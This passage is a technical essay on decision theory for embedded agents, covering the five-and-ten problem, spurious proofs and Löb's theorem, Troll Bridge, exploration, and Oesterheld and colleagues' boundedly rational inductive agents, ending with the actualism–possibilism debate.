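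A fairer agent would look for proofs in both directions and act on whichever it found first. In this simple universe, it would take the $10, because the shortest proofs derive the payoffs directly from the universe's code. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to analyse. If a complicated program produces the same payoffs, the shortest proof may be based on what the agent will do instead of on the program's code.

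An outsider who chose which proofs the agent saw could also exploit this weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it before acting. Checking doesn't protect the agent, because the misleading proof is valid.

### A little doubt about the hardware

Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving an agent a little doubt about what it will do is often not enough to solve the problem. Perhaps an agent should always have some doubt, since any machine can fail. But suppose it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and values both bills correctly in the other 5%. If it accepts the spurious proof within the 95%, it values the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, so it still takes the $5.

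If the agent doubted its own hardware, it would give every act a positive probability, which would remove the division by zero. But its scores might still not be sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but an agent with damaged circuits goes on to lose 100, then the agent scores going right at 10 − 100 = −90, because going right would prove that its circuits were damaged. So it goes left.

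That score correctly predicts how agents that go right will do, since all of them are damaged. But they are all damaged only because every working agent does this calculation and goes left, so the score doesn't measure what a working agent would gain by going right. Making the damage rarer wouldn't change the score, because the agent calculates it assuming that it has gone right.

### Playing chicken with the universe

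Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the agent from proving what it won't do. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some act, and if it can, it takes that act immediately. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains how this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", blocks spurious proofs.

If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to act on one. The agent also can't prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. The universe's code shows that taking it pays $10, and the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take it.

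The order in which the agent searches can provide the same protection. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent has a list of possible payoffs for each act and keeps the first one it can prove. If it could prove that it wouldn't take an act, it could prove every payoff on that act's list, so it would keep whichever came first. But suppose the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. If the agent could prove that it would take the $5, it would value the $10 at 0 and take the $5, so by Löb's theorem it takes the $5.

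If both lists start with the highest possible payoff, a proof that the agent won't take an act would instead make that act appear to earn that payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. An agent that reasons with probabilities could follow a similar rule by taking any act it gives probability 0. But in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

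*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises the possibility that something other than a proof could reveal the choice. It describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time, so a brain scan can show that it is about to choose 5. If the agent saw the scan and applied Nesov's rule to it, it would choose 10, and the picture would no longer be a reliable sign of its choice. The example is therefore possible only if the agent doesn't see the scan or doesn't apply the rule to it.

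### Taking the $10 at random

The agent could also occasionally choose a bill at random, as the gambler could have chosen slot machines to avoid giving up on a good one after early losses. A reader of *Decision Theory* suggests an agent that always has a tiny probability ε of taking the $10. If it believed that the $10 paid nothing, it would expect 5 − 5ε but receive 5 + 5ε on average. Acting on the belief would no longer make it true, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. Garrabrant replies that this is exploration, not just uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the $10.

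*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how exploration helps. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical claims using a kind of market where traders bet on them. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. This bet sets the market's estimate, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then void because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader can repeat it every round without losing money. If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses the bet. The agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

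Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could prove in every ordinary round that it wouldn't take the $10, and the spurious proof would return. It could also learn that taking the $10 yields $10 in exploratory rounds, yet conclude nothing about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do.

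Random acts can be dangerous, since an agent that tries everything may eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from them. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants to hire a person who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But an applicant who concluded that stealing is worthwhile, and became the kind of person who steals, wouldn't get the job.

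*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version with the two bills. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $1,000 if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't foresee exploration. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction is already fixed, so taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. The predictor comes to expect this, and the agent usually ends up with $10 instead of $1,005.

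This is close to Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist would say that the agent has learned the right values. Demski and Garrabrant note that examples like these seem to need something in the environment that resembles the agent or models it. Without that, the outcomes of random acts can be a good guide to the outcomes of deliberate ones.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that agents fail even if they follow Nesov's rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, the troll blows up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

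In the first version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its formal system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have a proof that crossing yields more. The two proofs together imply that it doesn't cross, but the agent can also prove from its own code that it does. Its system is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it doesn't cross.

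An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably refuse to cross the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's formal system is consistent, which the agent can't prove. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong.

The second version is about an agent that can take risks. It gives probability 0 to anything it can disprove, and follows three rules:

1. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
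2. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
3. Otherwise, it does whatever has the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a form of Nesov's rule, and ensure that the agent never has to condition on an act with probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The argument now goes as follows:

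1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose it crosses.
2. The agent believes what it can prove, so it gives crossing an expected utility of −10. Staying off the bridge is worth 0, so the third rule can't be why it crossed.
3. It must have crossed because of the first rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing pays −10.
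5. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross.

The argument that this agent won't cross doesn't depend on how likely it is to cross for a bad reason, or on how bad the explosion would be. The agent would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. If it weighed the risk instead, as one would expect, and thought there was one chance in 1,000 that it would cross for a bad reason, it would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. Changing the agent to cross when there is a tie doesn't help, because it still won't cross if the troll also punishes crossing after a tie.

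The agent only has to find this one short proof and believe it; it doesn't need to know every logical truth. *Troll Bridge* describes a version in which the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. In that version, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, until it finds the argument and stops crossing.

A related problem is that Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proofs to trust its own future reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. But the agent's probabilities don't protect it at the bridge, because a proof overrides them.

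### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think the agent reasons well. One paraphrases its reasoning: if I crossed, I would have proved that crossing was a good idea, which would mean I had proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge would blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would let her force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. She treats the move as evidence that she is a poor player, when she should judge it by its consequences.

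The reader replies that such caution can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day might rightly treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day. Demski accepts this, but only if the player has an independent reason to think the move foolish. The caution makes no sense if the move looks foolish only because she would play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks foolish. Demski concedes that the agent that needs proofs may be more like the cautious player. This defense doesn't apply to the agent that reasons with probabilities, because it had no reason to think crossing was foolish before it found the argument.

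Another reader suggests that the agent's conclusion is right for an onlooker but wrong for the agent. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only what crossing would cause.

Eisenstat's original post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, explains the error in causal terms. The agent's search for proofs causes its act, but the argument starts with the act and works back to what the search must have found. The argument is logically valid, but it doesn't answer the question of what would happen if the agent crossed. The agent treats crossing as evidence of a fault in itself, much as an evidential agent treats petting a kitten as evidence of a parasite.

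This seems the best diagnosis, at least for the agent that can take risks. That agent gives up $10 to avoid an explosion. Its only reason to expect the explosion is the argument, which works only because the agent would act on it.

An agent that scored crossing by what it would cause could ignore the proof and cross. But in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that if an agent's causal and evidential scores differ, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. An agent that scored crossing causally would be exposed to such bets unless its two scores agreed in practice.

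### Is the problem an artefact?

Some critics think we can learn nothing about choice from the five-and-ten problem. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* believes that spurious counterfactuals arise in this problem only because the agent's designers used the "if" of logic instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent isn't trying to maximise utility at all, because its code makes it look for one arbitrary kind of statement.

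The agent could easily get the right answer by ignoring its own code and reasoning only about the universe, which pays 10 to any program that outputs 10. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a similar approach, in which the agent imagines other agents that make each choice and evaluates them instead of itself. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* points out that an onlooker can always compare different agents in the same situation, even when only one choice is consistent with a particular agent's code.

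Demski agrees that this agent could solve the problem by ignoring its own code. But this works only if someone has already told the agent which part of the world is itself and which is the environment. Demski and Garrabrant argue that making this distinction is most of the difficulty. An onlooker can replace one agent with another and see how the payoff changes, but an agent inside the world sees only the action it takes and what follows, so it can't observe how the outcome depends on its choice.

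The line is especially hard to draw when the world contains copies of the agent. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant imagines an agent whose twin has the same code and faces the same two bills. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Suppose the agent never treats its own choice as certain, and takes the $5 if its proofs give conflicting values. It can still prove that its twin will take the $5, by the same use of Löb's theorem as before, and then prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. Leaving its own choice open doesn't help, because the spurious proof is now about the twin. An agent that ignored its own code would avoid this proof, but it could not recognise that its twin will make the same choice.

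The critics are right that the first agent fails because it uses the wrong kind of "if", but they still have to say what the right kind means and how an agent could learn it. People seem to manage without an answer. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows they will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. They take the $10 anyway, so the absurd belief does no harm. A formal agent can believe something equally absurd about taking the $10, and that belief can stop it from ever doing so.

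In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that agents should learn from experience what their actions would lead to, instead of deducing it. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges safely would value crossing at 10. If it then supposed it had a proof that crossing yields −10, its evidential score would fall, but its learned score would not. It would still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument would therefore fail at its second step, the agent would never get the proof, and the two scores would agree in practice. One reader worries about an agent willing to act against something it has proved. Demski accepts this so that the agent can cross the bridge. He had not yet worked out rules for learning such scores.

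## An offer that pays only if refused: learning to value options without contradiction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives rules for learning from experience which options to take. Part of the motivation is an offer that an all-knowing agent can't handle without contradicting itself.

A program must choose between a safe option, which pays 1/2, and a contrary option, which pays 1 if the program picks the safe option when run on this same problem and 0 otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues call this the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. Suppose the program is deterministic, knows what both options are worth, and picks the one worth more.

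1. If it picks the safe option, the contrary option is worth 1, so it has picked the worse option.
2. If it picks the contrary option, that option is worth 0, so it has again picked the worse option.

Both cases contradict the supposition, so no such program exists. More computing power wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes the program has all the knowledge it could use. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's proof about its own choice was valid but misleading, whereas here the agent can't even have a consistent set of beliefs about its options.

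The argument depends on what "worth" means. Someone who inspected the contrary option while the program was taking the safe one would find a 1 there. An evidential agent instead values the contrary option by what it will get if it takes it, which is always 0, so it takes the safe option. But once it is certain that it will take the safe option, valuing the contrary one requires conditioning on an act with probability 0, the same difficulty it had with the $10 bill.

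Randomising can also avoid the contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a machine that asks an oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then gives the other one. Any definite answer is wrong, so the oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin. Similarly, if the program picks the safe option half the time, and a separate random run of it determines what the contrary option pays, both options are worth 1/2 and the program is indifferent, like the assassin at the end of her deliberation. This doesn't help a program whose choices are fully predictable.

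### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) earlier used a similar offer against causal decision theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box he buys contains the $3 only 25% of the time. Buying one is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and he would do better to buy neither.

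A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Box 1 is full with probability 1 − p₁ and box 2 with probability 1 − p₂. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal score of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while declining has a score of $0.

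A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that he never had a chance at the million, but the buyer could have kept his money. The seller doesn't need to be especially good at predicting him. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. One box still has a causal score of at least $0.125, but the buyer loses 10 cents on average. Many people are about this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

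A second version makes the loss certain. The seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets him pay 20 cents to cancel the offer. He can't influence his Tuesday choice on Monday, so he predicts it as an onlooker would. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

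Schwarz argues in *More troublesome sequential choices*, much as Joyce does about the assassin, that a causal decision theorist should judge an act at the time of choosing, not just before deliberation. A box looks empty to the buyer when he leans towards taking it, and both look full when he leans towards declining, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee which box the buyer will end up taking, that box is full half the time. The buyer then gains 50 cents on average, while an evidential agent declines and gains nothing.

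If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, the buyer has no stable choice. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, but could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't determine what to do here. This reply seems to show that causal decision theory doesn't recommend the loss. But it leaves open what a predictable buyer should do, and a deterministic program is always predictable to a seller who has read its code.

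Other replies change how the buyer scores his options. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is probably empty. If he judged each purchase by the set that made it look worst, he would buy neither box, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) appeals to risk aversion in a related case with a safe envelope and two risky boxes. Solomon's agent counts an option's worst outcome in full and gives the chance of anything better less weight than its probability, for example by squaring that probability. If the buyer did this and thought a box 50% likely to be full, buying it would score −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so he would decline. But if he were sure he would decline, he should think each box at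 least 75% likely to be full. Buying would then score at least −1 + 3 × 0.5625, or about 0.69, so he would want to buy. Solomon accepts that risk aversion can't resolve every case of this kind.

### A digit nobody has computed

Suppose an agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on the binary digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard expected utility theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so the agent should work out the digit and bet if it is 1, but nobody can do that calculation. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible because distant digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, but the theory can't justify that choice.

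This is a problem of *logical uncertainty*, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as the question of how to assign something like probabilities to statements one has neither proved nor disproved. Logical inductors do this well. By definition, no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits at their prices. But an agent that relies on those prices can misjudge options it doesn't take, as happened with the $10 bill.

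### Promises, tests and records

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality without using the payoffs of untaken options. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In round t it picks an option and states an *estimate* eₜ of that option's reward. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1, and learns nothing about the other options.

The agent also has a set of *hypotheses*, such as all procedures that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis gives a *recommendation*, which is one of the options, and a *promise*, which is a forecast of the reward for taking that option. The agent must satisfy two conditions.

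*No overestimation* means the agent's estimates are not too high on average in the long run. For any positive number, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must eventually stay below that number as T grows. This is a weak condition, since an agent that always took the contrary option and estimated 0 would satisfy it.

*Coverage* concerns promises that the agent turns down. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis's promise is higher than the agent's estimate. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis's *record* is the sum of reward minus promise over those rounds. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record, checked at each rejection, falls without limit. So the agent may keep turning down a hypothesis's higher promises only if it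 keeps testing the hypothesis and the rewards keep falling short of the promises.

An agent that never overestimates in this sense and covers every hypothesis in its set is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*.

### How the agent comes to take the 1/2

Suppose such an agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer again and again. One of its hypotheses always recommends the safe option and promises 1/2.

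1. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it gets exactly 1/2, so the record stays at zero.
2. The record never falls, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.
3. After some round, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least 1/2.
4. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also approach at least 1/2.
5. The safe option pays 1/2 and the contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent must therefore take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
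6. Its average reward can't exceed 1/2, so its average estimate can't stay above 1/2 either. The estimates therefore settle at 1/2, again apart from a vanishing share of rounds.

Anyone can write down a hypothesis that promises more than 1/2, but the agent has a reason to reject it:

| Recommendation | Promise | Reward when tested | Change in record per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
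| Safe option | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Contrary option | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The agent must keep testing the last two hypotheses forever, but it can do so more and more rarely. Their records still fall without limit, so it can reject them in every round when it isn't testing them. While the agent is taking the safe option, it never needs to believe anything about what the contrary option contains, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

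The method needs the promises because average reward can rank a better rule below a worse one. Suppose an agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. If it tests the rule "take the largest" mainly on lists of small numbers, that rule will earn less than a worse rule tested on lists with larger numbers. But if a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises exactly that number, the reward matches the promise on every list.

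### Running an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, so the agent avoids the optimizer's curse in the long run even though it always follows the highest bid.

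Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that it can be tested again in case its early failures were bad luck. In round n, the hypothesis at position i on the list might get 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowance then adds up without limit over the rounds, but the combined allowance for all hypotheses in a single round shrinks to zero. The sum of all allowances given so far limits how much the agent can overestimate.

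Suppose the honest hypothesis, which promises 1/2 for the safe option, is first on the list in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. After the first round, it can always bid 1/2, so a rival loses at least 1/2 each time it wins with the contrary option. The rivals together receive an allowance of about 9.3 over the first million rounds, which is enough to pay for the contrary option in only about 20 of them.

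The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, because it runs only finitely many at any time and can add new ones as slowly as it likes. But it does need more, because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice in time could always promise 1 and recommend a different option. The agent would reject this hypothesis forever without ever testing it, which violates coverage. The agent can therefore handle offers that depend on its own choice only because it can compute more than its hypotheses can.

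### Learning to bet on pi

Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ or take a sure payment, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields the promised amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment.

Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the rounds it uses as tests will contain about as many ones as zeros. The average reward is then about 0.5, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test and should be about 1,000 after 100,000 tests, give or take a few hundred. The record doesn't fall without limit, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same argument works for any promise below 1/2, such as 0.499.

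The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 1/2 or the sure payment, whichever is higher, and its average reward must not fall short of that estimate. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by betting when the sure payment is below 1/2 and taking the payment when it is above. It has then learned to value an uncomputed digit at 1/2. It doesn't have to start with that value, so the theory can't guide a single bet on one digit. The theory also relies on the digits being hard to predict, which Oesterheld and colleagues assume because they know of no proof.

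### The main theorems

Both examples are instances of general results about the agent's average reward in the limit:

- *Guaranteed payoffs.* Suppose that every round includes an option that pays at least some amount whenever the agent takes it, and that a hypothesis can identify the option and compute the amount within the time limit. The agent's average reward is then at least the average of those amounts.
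- *Random payoffs.* Suppose that every round includes an identifiable option whose payoff is an independent random draw, with a mean that a hypothesis can compute. With probability 1, the agent earns at least the average of those means. The same holds for payoffs that are not random but look random to the agent, as the digits of pi may. The exact requirement is that no method within the agent's own computing limits can pick out in advance an endless series of rounds whose average payoff differs from the means.

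The result for guaranteed payoffs applies to several earlier problems, once their payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Taking the $10 bill always yields $10, so the agent learns to take it, whatever it could prove about itself. If the seller offered her boxes every day, the agent would stop losing money on average, because declining never costs anything. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to take one box.

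The last theorem is about two such agents that repeatedly play a game against each other. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed act. Each agent's average reward will be at least its maximin payoff, provided its hypotheses include those that always recommend the same act. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle as close to that pattern as one likes. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*.

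Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Betrayal guarantees a player at least 1/4, so the theorem allows the agents to learn to cooperate. If they do, fear of later punishment can't be the reason, because each agent cares only about its reward in the present round.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Its proof constructs agents that follow the chosen pattern in most rounds and test other acts only when the other player responds in the most damaging way. A hypothesis that recommends betrayal and promises a reward of 1 then fails every test, though it might have succeeded in an ordinary round. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld said that exact copies of an agent learn to cooperate, because whenever one betrays, the other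 does too. If the agents' hypotheses can vary their choices independently, cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to betray.

### The value of the option not taken

Bandit researchers usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by following the best single rule throughout. Calculating regret requires a payoff for every untaken option. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that takes the safe option in a fraction f of rounds earns an average of f/2 per round. With the contents of the options held fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned 1/2 per round, and always taking the contrary option would have averaged f. The larger of these is always at least 1/4 more than f/2, so no deterministic agent can have average regret below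 1/4.

An agent with an unpredictable coin can remove its regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it sometimes shouldn't. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes B gets only 0.25 but has no regret. A two-boxer might accept the lower reward, since B never pays less than A. The new criterion favours A because it counts only the rewards the agent receives. This agrees with one-boxers but doesn't settle their dispute with two-boxers.

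The new criterion also leaves open how an agent should reason about options it doesn't take. An agent that has learned to take the safe option has an estimate of that option's value, but no view about what the other option would have paid. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that treating such values as the agent's own inventions doesn't answer this question. Oesterheld and colleagues have shown that an agent can learn to choose well without an answer, at least in problems it meets often enough.

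### How long is the long run?

All the guarantees concern averages in the limit, and getting close to that limit may take very many rounds. Suppose an agent's first hypothesis reliably delivers 0.4, and a hypothesis that would deliver 0.9 is at position 1,000 on the list. Under the allowance schedule described above, the better hypothesis can't outbid the first until its allowance adds up to more than 0.4. The number of rounds this takes has over 170,000 digits. Replacing n with √n in the schedule cuts the wait to about 40 billion rounds. But in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent could then waste about 2,600 of its first million rounds instead of 20.

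The agent also never stops testing bad hypotheses. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which hardly moves the prices. But as Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP, a decision-maker can test a hypothesis only by taking the action it recommends, even if that is disastrous. The agent's choices therefore settle only in the sense that exceptions become rare. This is a serious weakness if a single exception could destroy the agent, since the theorems assume there will always be another round.

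Finally, the agent is *myopic*, meaning it aims only at the reward in the current round. It would take a blue box with a high reward even if this meant low rewards for the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggested also paying each winning hypothesis the later rewards, discounted for delay, but had not analysed this in detail. A hypothesis with a good long-term plan would have to lower its bids, because a worse hypothesis might win a later auction and interrupt the plan.

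Letting hypotheses buy whole plans would prevent such interruptions, but then a hypothesis that bought a plan early could block better ones. Forcing it to sell to any higher bidder would lower the amount it should bid. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.3 depending on a coin toss along the way, so it is worth 0.6 at the start. If a hypothesis buys the plan for 0.6, a rival can wait for the toss and buy it for slightly more than 0.6 only when the toss goes well. The original buyer then gets about 0.6 or 0.3, an average of 0.45. It should bid no more than that, so the agent may follow a plan worth only 0.5 instead.

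## Sink or swim: an agent that must predict its own next steps

The agent that learned to take the safe option cared only about its reward in the current round. An agent that also cares about later rounds has to score each act by what will follow, including its own later choices. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates why this is difficult with an example he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor.

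An agent on one island wants to get to another. It is an excellent swimmer, so it could jump in and swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0, reaching the other island is worth 10, and drowning is worth −100. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

But suppose the agent isn't certain that it would carry out this plan. If it gives probability q to swimming once it has jumped, jumping is worth

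10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100

This is positive only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.909. If q is 0.9, jumping scores −1, so the agent stays where it is.

In fact, the agent would have swum, because once in the water it would have compared 10 for swimming with −100 for sinking. It underestimates the probability that it would swim by 0.1, and so misses out on a utility of 10. Staying on the island gives it no evidence that would correct the estimate. The gambler who gave up on a good slot machine was stuck in a similar way, though her mistake was about the machine rather than her own behaviour.

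The agent can have a reason to find out whether it would swim if it expects more crossings. Suppose it thinks it is either an agent that always swims, with probability 0.9, or one that always sinks. If it could cross twice, gaining 10 each time, jumping would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. But if drowning were worth −1,000, it would need to expect at least 12 crossings, and if it discounted later crossings heavily enough, no number would be sufficient.

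### The best continuation or the expected one

The agent could instead score jumping by the best thing it could do next. Jumping would then be worth 10, and the agent would jump. Moral philosophers have long disputed which of these ways of judging an act is right.

Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom a graduate student has asked to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. She can write it, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) used a variant in *Oughts, options, and actualism* to defend the view that she should decline.

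That view is *actualism*, which judges an act by what would actually follow if the agent performed it. *Possibilism* holds that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her over her life, so on this view Procrastinate ought to say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the arguments on each side.

The main argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice can produce the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees, the student gets nothing, and under possibilism she ought to agree even if the consequences were far worse. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists reply that the right thing to tell someone may be false. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, and who must turn right to save hundreds of lives. We should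 tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. This is a good answer about advisers, but it doesn't help Procrastinate when she is deciding for herself, since she isn't trying to trick herself.

The best argument for possibilism is that only her own later choice would stop Procrastinate from writing the review. Actualism seems to excuse her from agreeing to write it because she is unreliable. Possibilists can accept that *if* she isn't going to write the review, she ought to decline. They deny only that this cancels her obligation to agree and write it.

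Actualism can also give her obligations that she can't fulfil together. Declining is better than agreeing, because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed, but agreeing *and* writing the review is better than declining. So it seems that she ought to decline and also ought to agree and write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for Jackson and Pargetter's version, though Jackson and Pargetter say that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought to do.

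Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an option. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. If "jump and swim" is a single option, it is worth 10 on either view. If the agent can choose only whether to jump, the value of jumping depends on what the agent will do next. Smith proposed that a later act is available now only if the agent, wanting now to perform it, would perform it later. That seems the right test for an agent making plans, because it can't use an option that it can't bring about by deciding on it.

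The philosophers usually stipulate what Procrastinate would do, so her pessimism about herself is correct. The agent on the island, however, is wrong about itself. An actualist who knew the facts would tell it to jump, and it stays only because it has to rely on its own forecast.

### A robot that does not act as planned

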